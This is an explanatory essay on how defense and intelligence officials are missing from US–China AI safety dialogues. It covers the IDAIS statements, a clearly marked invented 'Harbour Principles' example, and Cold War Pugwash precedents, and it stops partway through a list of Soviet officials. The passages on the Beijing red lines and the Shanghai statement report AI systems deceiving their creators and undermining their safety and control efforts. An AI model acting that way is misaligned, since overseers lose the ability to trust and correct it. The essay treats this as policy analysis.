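# The absence of military and intelligence officials from cross-border AI safety dialogues

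## What it means for defense and intelligence officials to be absent

AI safety dialogues between countries are official or unofficial meetings at which participants discuss the dangers of advanced AI and ways to reduce them. Those between the United States and China draw the most attention because the two countries lead in building the technology. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that began in 2023, mostly bring together scientists, while a dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington runs with Tsinghua University in Beijing has included retired officers. At many of these meetings, nobody speaks for a defense establishment (a state's armed forces, defense ministry, weapons laboratories and military research institutes) or an intelligence service. Yet these institutions decide how soldiers and spies use AI. An agreement made without them may never reach them, or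 may reach them only indirectly, through the leader who commands them or the companies that sell to them.

### Three tracks

Diplomats call talks Track 1 when serving officials speak for their governments. The United States and China held Track 1 talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The China analyst Matt Sheehan lists the delegations in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* China sent its foreign ministry, its science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission. The United States sent the White House National Security Council, the State Department and, as far as Sheehan knows, only one other agency, the Commerce Department. No defense ministry appears on either list, so even official talks can leave the military out. The Pentagon did have an indirect link to the talks, since the defense secretary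 sits on the National Security Council by law.

Track 1.5 dialogues bring together outside experts and serving officials who attend in a private capacity. The third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue met in Beijing on 25 August 2026. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), people from Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks met an American group that included the Asia Society, with AI, trade and political trust on the agenda.

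Track 2 dialogues bring together people outside government, often former officials. In October 2025, former officials, academics and people from industry met off the record in Beijing for four days to discuss semiconductors and other digital issues, then published the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Such agreements do not bind governments. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, sees this as an advantage. In the Brookings episode, he said that governments keep "total deniability" and can pick up an idea or walk away from it.

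Officials sometimes take up ideas from unofficial talks. DefenseScoop (2024) quoted the view that AI would probably not have been among the seven results of the November 2023 Biden–Xi summit if Track 2 talks had not prepared officials for such a complicated subject. That is one person's judgment and can't be tested, but it describes how organizers of unofficial meetings usually hope to have an effect.

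### Who is in the room

A dialogue's track indicates how officially participants speak, but not what they know about weapons or whom they can contact afterwards. Six kinds of participant attend these dialogues.

| Participant | What the person knows | What the person can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Serving officer | Current systems, plans and procedures, many of them secret | Report up the chain of command and carry out any order that follows |
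| Retired officer | How the service works and what commanders would refuse, though this knowledge ages | Talk to former colleagues |
| Military academic, at a defense university or military research institute | Doctrine, and the arguments inside the service about it | Write and teach for an audience of officers |
| Weapons scientist | What a weapon can do, and how to test or inspect it | Advise designers, negotiators and inspectors, within secrecy rules |
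| Civilian adviser with access to officials | What leaders worry about, and when they are ready to listen | Brief a minister or a head of government |
| Scientist without such access | How AI models work and fail | Publish, sign statements, persuade other scientists |

The rows overlap, since a Chinese military academic may hold a rank and also count as a serving officer. A reader who sees only an author's employer may also mistake a paper for a government position. Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, but they state in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that the views are their own and not the laboratory's.

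Unofficial talks tend to be weak in the last column. Sheehan finds that in China the people best placed to talk to Americans often lack power, while powerful people often lack the experience or the wish to talk. He warns that parts of his account are informed speculation, and he is writing about civilian agencies. The military is presumably even harder to reach. Washington has a similar problem. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes the researchers who attend Track 2 dialogues and the specialists who brief congressional committees on AI as largely separate professional circles.

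### Why a civilian agreement runs into military use

The absence of defense and intelligence officials matters largely because military and civilian AI can be the same product. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Hatz (2025) found this contrast repeatedly in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works comparing the two. A company that trains a model to answer customers' letters can sell the same model to an air force. Fujimoto and Benz report that defense contractors have already partnered with AI companies to build military applications on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They define military AI as any AI that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use, so a civilian model can become military AI without any change to its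 code.

The people who draft a "civilian" agreement on frontier AI have to decide how it applies to military customers. They can cover military use explicitly, write a national security exemption for defense and intelligence work, or leave the subject out. Leaving it out is easiest when nobody from a defense ministry is there to object, and it lets each government interpret the text as it likes.

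Whether a rule negotiated by civilians affects the military depends largely on the stage at which it applies. A rule about how companies offer a model to the public does not cover military use, but a rule about how they train and test the model affects every buyer's copy, including the army's, at least until the army alters its copy or trains its own model. The subjects that civilian negotiators find easiest to discuss tend to concern public products. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries and found strong or moderate overlap on matters such as transparency to users and the reliability of systems. Officials could agree on both without discussing armed forces.

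### Who controls the three areas

The absence of these officials matters in three areas. Military AI ranges from logistics and planning aids to targeting and autonomous weapons. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of an attack and that authorize and transmit an order to use nuclear weapons. Intelligence uses of AI include espionage, interception, surveillance, covert action and analysis.

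In the United States, the president commands the armed forces, directs the intelligence agencies and alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Below the president, the defense secretary runs the services that buy, test and field military AI, and the Pentagon also operates the nuclear forces. Fujimoto and Benz describe Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon strategy for linking sensors and commanders across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, in which AI sorts incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. A promise about AI in ordinary command networks would therefore also affect nuclear command. Responsibility for intelligence is more divided, since the Central Intelligence Agency is outside the Pentagon but the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign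 communications, is part of it.

In China, by contrast, the foreign ministry and the armed forces are under separate bodies, which affects what officials from each can promise. The *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018), as published by China Daily, puts the ministries under the State Council, the cabinet, and Article 89 gives the State Council the power to manage foreign affairs and conclude treaties. Article 93 gives leadership of the armed forces to the Central Military Commission. Both bodies answer to the national legislature and its standing committee, and neither has authority over the other. A Chinese foreign ministry official who signs a document on AI therefore belongs to a hierarchy that does not command the armed forces.

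Two formal channels connect China's civilian institutions to its military. The legislature's standing committee decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, so a ratified treaty would come to the army from a body that, at least on paper, ranks above it. The State Council and the Central Military Commission can also act together, and they issue some national defense regulations jointly, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. A joint statement by diplomats need not go through either channel.

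The Communist Party has its own military commission, usually with the same members as the state commission. Erickson (2009), a scholar of the Chinese military, wrote that the state commission only approves what the party commission decides, and that China created its Ministry of National Defense to deal with foreign counterparts and gave it no independent authority. The description is old, but it still matters when deciding whom to invite to a dialogue. A foreign negotiator should treat a Chinese defense ministry official as a channel to the command, not as the command itself.

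When the party raised Gen. Zhang Shengmin to its Politburo on 29 October 2026, he was the only member of China's Central Military Commission besides its chairman, Xi Jinping, according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026). The commission had seven members in 2022, and the party announced nobody to fill the empty seats, the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported in *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026). Very few people could now commit the Chinese military to anything. But Xi leads both the party and the commission, so he can direct the ministries and the armed forces together.

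China's regional theatre commands direct only the non-nuclear operations in their areas, and the commission makes the final decisions, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's military structure*. Nuclear decisions may have to be made quickly. Erickson (2025), summarizing a Pentagon report, writes that a Chinese satellite takes about 90 seconds to detect the launch of an intercontinental missile, and that the alert reaches a command center in three to four minutes. Such short intervals give any military a motive to use software to help judge a warning. The same Pentagon report also describes China's growing efforts to put AI into unmanned systems, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2025).

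China's intelligence work is split between a government ministry and the military. Sheehan notes that the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. The military's Cyberspace Force answers directly to the Central Military Commission, according to *China's DF-16 has between 3 and 4 RV options*, an article in the Indian defense publication IMR. An agreement on AI and hacking could therefore satisfy the ministry without affecting the Cyberspace Force.

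### Four questions, tried on an invented agreement

Suppose twenty scientists and former officials from the United States and China meet in Singapore and publish a page of "Harbour Principles". They write that no developer should deploy a frontier model that can break into an electricity grid's control systems until outside testers have checked its safeguards. Six months later, the US Commerce Department and China's science ministry welcome the principles in a joint statement. Four questions help show how far such a text affects defense and intelligence work.

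The text does not name military or intelligence use. "Developer" might or might not include an army laboratory, and "deploy" might or might not include handing the model to a cyber unit. The gap is serious here because breaking into a rival's grid is exactly what a cyber unit might want a model for.

A government that welcomes a text has adopted it only in a weak sense. Welcoming a text is a weaker step than signing a commitment, which is weaker than passing a law or ratifying a treaty. It also matters which part of the government welcomed the text, since neither the Commerce Department nor the science ministry commands troops. Comparing the two governments' readouts, the summaries each publishes after a meeting, can show whether they describe the same promise.

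Evidence that the services have changed their practice would be an order, a canceled program, a clause in a purchase contract or a new step in test and evaluation, the procedures by which a military checks that a system works safely. The change would also have to result from the principles. If the Pentagon already tested such models before fielding them, its tests would not show that Singapore had any effect. Practice could also change without an order if a company built the safeguards into the one model it sells to everybody, though a military customer might pay for a version without them. An order might also not be followed. ABC Color reports a speech in which Xi complained that officials carried out some party directives wrongly or not at all.

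*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as the processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that the other is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Arms inspectors have had physical things to measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, one banned and one allowed, that looked alike from outside but that inspectors could tell apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test that would show in advance what harm an AI system might do.

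In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues give the most detailed plan for filling that gap. Inspectors would confirm that a country's declared computing was what the country said it was, and that it had hidden none. They propose six layers of checks: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They concede that much of the hardware does not yet exist or has not faced serious attack. The scheme covers work on thousands of chips over several months, so it might one day catch the training of a model that broke the Harbour Principles, but it would miss a finished copy running on a few servers at an air base. A government would probably rely on its intelligence agencies to find that copy, and their officials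 were not in Singapore.

If the principles added the words "including models that armed forces or spies operate", the answer to the question about naming would become yes, but the other three answers would not improve. The joint statement might even disappear, because the science ministry in Beijing has no authority to welcome a limit on the Central Military Commission.

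## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023 to 2026

The Harbour Principles are fictional, but scientists from China and the West have published five real texts of the same kind since 2023, through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four professors convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, now runs the series and, according to IDAIS, takes no money from corporate AI labs.

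### Five meetings

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, organized it with Russell's research center and the Ditchley Foundation, partly to inform talks between governments, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, dates the meeting to 18–20 October 2023. The participants released their statement on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit.

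| Meeting | Hosts | Signatories | Officials the scientists met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | FAR AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | 19 | None reported |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | 24 | Senior Chinese officials, on the second day |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | 32 | Policymakers and former heads of state, for the later part |
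| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | 32 | Senior Chinese officials, after the technical sessions |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | The four conveners and others | None reported |

The counts come from the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, with Zhang added to the Venice list. That page omits him, although he convened the meeting and IDAIS elsewhere marks him as a signatory.

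In Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, the scientists first agreed on a text among themselves and then took it to people with more power. They spent their second day in Beijing with senior officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to the organizers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Former heads of state joined the Venice meeting partway through, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. IDAIS names one of them, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who also signed the statement. The organizers' accounts do not name the Chinese officials or their ministries, so a defense official could have been among them, though nothing in the accounts suggests it.

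### Who signed

Fifty-eight people signed at least one of the first four statements. Seven signed all four: the conveners, the law and governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave of FAR AI, and Heide.

IDAIS lists none of the 58 signatories under a defense or intelligence title, or as a serving or retired officer, military academic or weapons scientist. Most are computer scientists or scholars of AI policy. A few are better described as civilian advisers with access to officials, such as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. At least seven worked for or ran companies. Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, held a senior post at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Because a serving official signed, the Venice meeting was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track 2.

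The signatories' listed titles do not cover their whole careers. Ed Felten signed the Oxford statement as a Princeton professor, but he was then also a member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews the counterterrorism work of US intelligence agencies. He did not speak for the agencies, but he knew more about them than his listed title suggested. No one signed as a defense or intelligence official, but the lists cannot show how many signatories, if any, had worked in those fields.

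The signatory lists are also not complete records of attendance. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting that his laboratory co-hosted, but he is not on its list. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organizers, suggests that it may sometimes be best to publish only some participants' names, because attendance can be politically risky. Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum, had therefore considered this option, but there is no sign that IDAIS has withheld any names.

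Some signatories had a connection to defense through their employers. Zhipu AI's chief executive signed in Beijing and its chief scientist in Venice. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the company on its export blacklist, alleging that its research helped modernize China's military, which Zhipu denied. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Shanghai in July 2025, the same month the Pentagon announced a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. These signatories did not represent a military, but their companies could limit what they sell to one.

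Russell has campaigned against lethal autonomous weapons for years. In 2017 he helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of killer drones, with the Future of Life Institute, which another signatory, Max Tegmark, co-founded. Russell also signed a declaration that The Elders, a group of former leaders, published in March 2026. Its Chinese version, *各国政府必须立即采取行动，为公共利益管理人工智能* (2026), argues that militaries are putting commercial AI into weapons too early and that these systems have already led to violations of international law. At least one of the IDAIS conveners was willing to criticize armed forces in public. The IDAIS texts contain no comparable criticism, probably because of the kind of consensus the meetings seek.

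### What the scientists wrote about weapons and cyberattacks

CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces the Oxford statement in full. The signatories warned that frontier systems "may soon be capable enough to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction". They asked governments to register the creation, sale or use of models above a certain capability, to monitor large data centers, and to require independent audits. They also wanted governments to agree on red lines, and crossing them would require the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies, but they did not yet define them.

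A duty to register the "use" of a model would cover an air force that used one, if governments applied it literally. But the air force would report to its own government, and a rival would learn nothing unless the two governments shared their registers, which the signatories did not propose. They came closest to addressing an arms race when they asked governments to "rein in reckless competition".

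In Beijing the signatories defined the red lines, calling for a ban on developing systems that could copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* quotes them as saying that during the Cold War "international scientific and governmental co-ordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". They credited governments as well as scientists, and Cold War governments negotiated about weapons with the help of people who built and commanded them.

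The Venice statement proposed ways to enforce the red lines. National AI safety authorities would agree on registration, incident reporting and emergency plans, and developers would have to show those authorities that a powerful system was safe before releasing it. Independent auditors would check the evidence. The Shanghai meeting dealt with deception by AI systems, and its signatories wrote that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". IDAIS's summary of the statement does not mention weapons. But a model that deceives its operators would be at least as dangerous in a military headquarters as in an office, so a defense ministry that had no part in the meeting could still use research on deception.

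The London statement focuses the most on attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints it in Chinese and English. The signatories predicted that within a year, people or groups outside government with "minimal capacity" would gain certain cyberattack capabilities that had until then required a state's resources. Such groups could shut down hospitals, water supplies or air traffic control. The signatories expected the risk from biology to develop more slowly. They asked governments and developers to set thresholds that would trigger testing before release, and to write the thresholds into a legal compact rather than rely on voluntary commitments alone. They also proposed giving vetted defenders early access to powerful models so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them.

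The signatories took states' own possession of these capabilities for granted. They asked states to stop the capabilities from spreading but did not ask them to limit their own use. The closest they came to asking for such a limit was a request that research on biological defense avoid advancing offensive capabilities as a byproduct.

The English and Chinese versions also define non-state actors differently. The English footnote defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that have the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorization. If a government paid a private hacking firm to break into another country's power company, the English definition would appear to cover the firm because it is non-governmental, but the Chinese definition would not because the government authorized the attack.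 The difference may be an accident of translation, but negotiators turning the text into a compact would have to settle it, and intelligence services would care how they did so.

Two of the recommendations would involve intelligence services directly. The signatories asked governments to draw on their national cybersecurity agencies, and Britain's is part of GCHQ, its signals intelligence service. They also called for mechanisms to disclose software vulnerabilities. An intelligence service that finds a flaw in an operating system can report it to the manufacturer or keep it for its own operations, and the London text does not address that choice.

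### Whether the Beijing red lines would bind an army

The Beijing red lines apply to AI systems regardless of who builds them, with no exemption for national security. They rule out systems that would substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions, and systems that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing serious financial loss or equivalent harm. A military laboratory that trained such a system would cross the line as clearly as a company would. *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence (IDAIS)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, classifies the text as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector.

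The red line on weapons would affect states differently depending on the weapon. Most states have already renounced biological and chemical weapons by treaty, so here the red line mostly extends an existing ban to the use of AI. No such treaty requires the nuclear powers to give up their warheads, and a US or Chinese weapons laboratory that used AI to help design one would cross the red line in the course of its ordinary work. No treaty bans military cyber operations in general either, and a commander could argue that an AI system used in one had not acted autonomously because an officer had approved the target.

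The red lines constrain armed forces weakly, mainly because of how they would be enforced. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the Noema article that carries the Venice statement, would require "frontier AI developers" to demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines like the Beijing ones. It also suggests that governments could make market access depend on compliance. The effect on an army would depend on who builds its model.

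- If the army buys the same model as everybody else, it gets the company's safeguards too, at least at first.
- If a company builds a special version for a military cyber unit, the company still counts as a developer, but the safety authority would need access to a classified contract to examine the work.
- If a military laboratory trains its own model, it could count as a developer in the ordinary sense of the word, but it sells nothing and so has no market access to lose. A civilian safety authority would also need a legal power to inspect the laboratory, which the Venice signatories do not discuss.

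The red lines would work best on military AI that armed forces buy off the shelf and would have little effect on systems they build in secret. A defense official at the dialogues would probably have asked for an exemption. IDAIS avoided that dispute and kept the red lines free of exceptions, but it produced no evidence that any military would accept them.

### The case for keeping the meetings scientific

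Guest and colleagues published their guide on 31 October 2023, the same day as the Oxford statement. They wrote it for organizers of meetings about catastrophic accidents with AI systems that do not follow their makers' intentions. Participants would come from at least the United States and China, would not officially represent their governments, and would mostly have technical training. The guide drew on handbooks about unofficial diplomacy and on earlier meetings, including the Pugwash Conferences, Cold War talks among scientists that also included weapons experts and government advisers. Guest and colleagues acknowledged having little experience of AI safety dialogues in particular.

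Guest and colleagues advised organizers that it may help not to dwell on military applications such as cyberattacks and submarine detection. People often treat national security as a contest in which one country's gain is another's loss, whereas an AI accident might hurt everyone. Guest and colleagues also worried that evidence of AI's dangers would show people how powerful it is. They had repeatedly seen people in policy and research respond to warnings about large-scale risks partly by wanting their own group to develop AI faster. An officer whose job is to stay ahead of a rival would have even more reason to respond that way.

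Keeping the meetings scientific also helps because technical questions often have answers that people from rival countries can work out together, which builds habits that help when they turn to policy. The guide recommends the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. It also warns that institutions might refuse to send their researchers for fear that rivals would pick up valuable technical knowledge. An intelligence officer at the table would increase that fear and make it easier for critics at home to accuse the scientists of helping an adversary, a danger the guide discusses at length. Keeping the meetings scientific also lets governments keep the deniability that Edelman valued in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks.

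The guide cites the Asilomar Conference of 1975 as a case in which scientists changed practice on their own. Biologists there recommended safety rules for research that combined genetic material (recombinant DNA), and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and similar organizations abroad adopted them. But the NIH paid for much of the research and could attach conditions to its money. No civilian research agency has similar financial leverage over a military cyber unit. Asilomar is therefore better evidence that scientists can influence their own laboratories than that they can influence armed forces.

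Parts of the guide also support the opposite case. It recommends choosing participants with good connections to the groups that a dialogue hopes to influence. A footnote repeats an example from Peter Jones, who has run unofficial talks of this kind, in which a small working group of Indian and Pakistani submariners might break a deadlock that the larger group could not, because their common experience gives them a basis for trust. A shared profession can therefore help military officers, as well as scientists, talk across a hostile border. Guest and colleagues expected other types of dialogue to complement the one they described, and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which includes retired officers, is one example.

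Their argument is strongest for questions such as whether a model deceives its developers, where a general would have little to add. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because much of the relevant experience belongs to people IDAIS does not invite. By the time of the London meeting, the organizers had chosen a subject that the guide listed among military applications. They kept the discussion from becoming a quarrel between states by limiting it to attackers outside government. As a result, the recommendations did not cover states, which are the most capable attackers.

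### What governments did with the statements

Zhang claimed after the Venice meeting that the IDAIS statements had served as "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, in writing policies and regulations. If he is right, the scientists influenced governments in a way that a list of participants would not show. But Zhang is one of the conveners, and he named no government other than China's and no specific policy, regulation or department.

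Ideas from the statements have spread beyond the dialogues, though often through people who signed one of them. The ITU's 2025 report on AI governance cites the Oxford and Beijing statements. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, cited the Beijing dialogue as an inspiration for international red lines. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement a year later. Bengio and Zeng Yi, who both signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, appear on the website of AI Red Lines, a campaign whose wider group of supporters includes Nobel laureates.

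This evidence does not show that any government changed a rule because of IDAIS. The Chinese officials' enthusiasm in Beijing comes closest, but only the organizers have reported it publicly. Zhang's claim would be better supported if a regulation borrowed the scientists' wording or an official described using it. Similar wording alone would not be conclusive, because many of the same experts advise governments directly. AGORA lists the Beijing statement as "enacted" on 11 March 2024, which could mislead readers because the signatories issued the text that day but had no power to enact anything for a state.

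The four questions from the Harbour Principles give a similar result. The Oxford and London statements do not mention armed forces or intelligence services, and neither do the organizers' summaries of the other three statements. The Beijing red lines cover military systems only because the signatories did not exempt them. No government has signed any of the five statements, and enthusiasm at a private meeting is even weaker support than the public welcome two ministries gave the Harbour Principles. The organizers do not claim that any military order, contract or test procedure has changed. Zhang's claim concerns policies and regulations, and he did not suggest that these extended to the armed forces.

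Verification remains mostly a research program. In Venice the signatories asked for methods that would let states check the safety claims of developers "and potentially other states". In Shanghai they wanted red lines that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. In London they asked each leading AI jurisdiction to build its own capacity to test models for cyberattack capabilities, which Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists among the declaration's priorities.

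Domestic tests could keep a dangerous model from criminals, but neither Beijing nor Washington would learn from them what the other's cyber units were using. The tests might even help those units, because a government that found before release that a model could break into important systems could delay the release while its own services studied it. The London signatories did not propose a rule against that.

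## Cold War scientists' talks that included weapons experts and advisers

People who praise the AI scientists' dialogues often compare them with the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, a series of meetings about nuclear weapons that began in 1957. Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema, made this comparison when he introduced the Venice statement, crediting Pugwash with influence on treaties about nuclear tests, proliferation and missile defense, and on the conventions against chemical and biological weapons. However, several leading Pugwash scientists had helped to build nuclear weapons or advised governments about them, and later projects that took foreigners near Soviet and Chinese weapons sites needed the consent of the people who ran those sites. These facts weaken the comparison's suggestion that scientists without official posts can change what armed forces do.

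### How close the Pugwash scientists were to weapons

The Pugwash conferences grew out of a manifesto that Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others issued in July 1955. The year before, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash. According to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018), the organizers invited them as individuals, not as representatives of governments. Pugwash was therefore formally a Track 2 dialogue, as IDAIS mostly is.

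Unlike the AI scientists, several Pugwash participants had worked on nuclear weapons. Joseph Rotblat, who ran Pugwash until 1973, had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. According to Sachse, so had one of the three American members of the Pugwash committee in 1960. British Pugwash (2025) counts among its past leaders Rudolf Peierls, who had helped persuade the British government in 1940 that an atomic bomb was possible. In an interview with Spencer in *The impact of Pugwash*, Ruth Adams, who knew many of the Soviet participants, recalled the physicist Igor Tamm, who had worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb.

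Some participants also had access to leaders. In the 1960s the host country's science academy usually paid for a conference, and in several countries the academies acted as go-betweens with the government. Heads of state sent messages for the opening ceremonies. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, a participant in US–Soviet exchanges recalled talking with Henry Kissinger in his Washington office before trips to Moscow. The scientists could not speak for a government, but they knew how the weapons worked and could talk to people who decided what to do with them.

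This closeness damaged their reputation with some people. Kraft and colleagues note that critics have described scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. The organizers worried about such charges from the start. They cut ties with their first sponsor, the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, after Americans came to see his anti-war activities as pro-Soviet.

### What Pugwash contributed to two treaties

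The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. British Pugwash says that the Pugwash conferences have been widely credited with laying the treaty's foundations. More cautiously, Kraft and colleagues think that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments make policy, and may have influenced policy directly. For the test ban, influence on the climate of opinion is easier to believe, because Pugwash gave scientists an early place to discuss what fallout did to human health, and the treaty banned the tests that spread most of it.

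The treaty's limits came out of official disputes. In the spring of 1958, a US panel studied whether the country could safely stop testing. Its members came from the president's science advisers, the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the warheads, according to Lay (1958), in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. Scientists from the two countries also met at an official technical conference on how to detect tests. Barth (1998), in *Science and politics in early nuclear test ban negotiations*, reports that despite their common training, they disagreed along national lines about what the instruments could do, which theories held and how to read the data.

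*An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the treaty left out underground tests because the Soviet Union would not accept the inspections that Washington wanted at the sites of suspicious tremors. Pugwash may have strengthened the demand for a ban, but it did not settle the dispute over inspections.

The case that Pugwash had influence is stronger for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defenses against nuclear missiles. Many scientists argued that such defenses made war more likely. A country with good defenses might strike first, trusting them to stop whatever missiles its enemy had left, and the enemy would build more missiles to get through. Kraft and colleagues cite the historian Matthew Evangelista, who credits Pugwash with a role in preparing the treaty in his book *Unarmed Forces*.

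Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov could carry the argument to Soviet leaders, and Rotblat credited them both, Spencer reports. Artsimovich led Soviet research on nuclear fusion and Millionshchikov was a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, according to Physics Today. When a leading Soviet physicist suggested beam weapons in space in 1969, criticism from Artsimovich and a colleague defeated the idea inside the academy, according to a 1989 Physics Today article by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov.

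The treaty might have been reached without Pugwash. Soviet leaders had other reasons to limit missile defenses, which were expensive and might not have worked. Many of the relevant records are still secret, and Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, adds that the meetings' privacy and the organization's complicated structure make research difficult. Governments also wrote the treaty themselves, and both delegations included senior military officers. The scientists may have changed what leaders wanted from the talks, but the officers still had a say in the terms.

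### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk, 1986

The best-documented case of scientists getting past a military's objections began in August 1985, when the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped his country's nuclear tests and challenged the United States to do the same. President Ronald Reagan refused, saying that nobody could verify the halt. Velikhov, by then a vice president of the Soviet Academy, suggested inviting a credible third party to check, according to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), a memoir by the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel.

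The checking would rely on seismometers, which record the waves that an underground explosion sends through the ground. The waves weaken with distance, so an instrument near a test site can detect smaller explosions than one abroad. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that often sued the US government, had already thought of placing instruments around both countries' test sites. Von Hippel helped connect him with Velikhov. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) records that the council and the academy agreed on 28 May 1986 to set up three stations around the main test site in each country.

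Neither side acted entirely on its own. Cochran and the council's chairman had briefed Deputy Secretary of State John Whitehead before leaving for Moscow. Whitehead wrote back to remind them of US policy but did not tell them to stay home, Cochran recalls in Columbia University's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026).

Velikhov had much better connections. According to Physics Today (2013), he advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on advanced weapons and belonged to Gorbachev's "brain trust". In *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997* (Russian Peace and Democracy, 1997), he said he had discussed the idea with Gorbachev and with Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, before raising it with the Americans in 1985. Formal permission came later.

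It came very late. Cochran's team reached Moscow on 3 July 1986 with 20 tons of equipment, and learned that it could not go to the test site. Velikhov was in the hospital. To remove one obstacle, Cochran agreed to a memorandum stating that the project did not need to record nuclear weapons tests. On 9 July the party approved the stations. In the CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), its leaders accepted a memo from six officials:

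- Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister
- Sergei Sokolov, the defense minister
- Filipp Bobkov, a deputy head of the KGB, the security and intelligence service
- Efim Slavsky, whose ministry made the nuclear weapons
- Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Politburo, the party's top body
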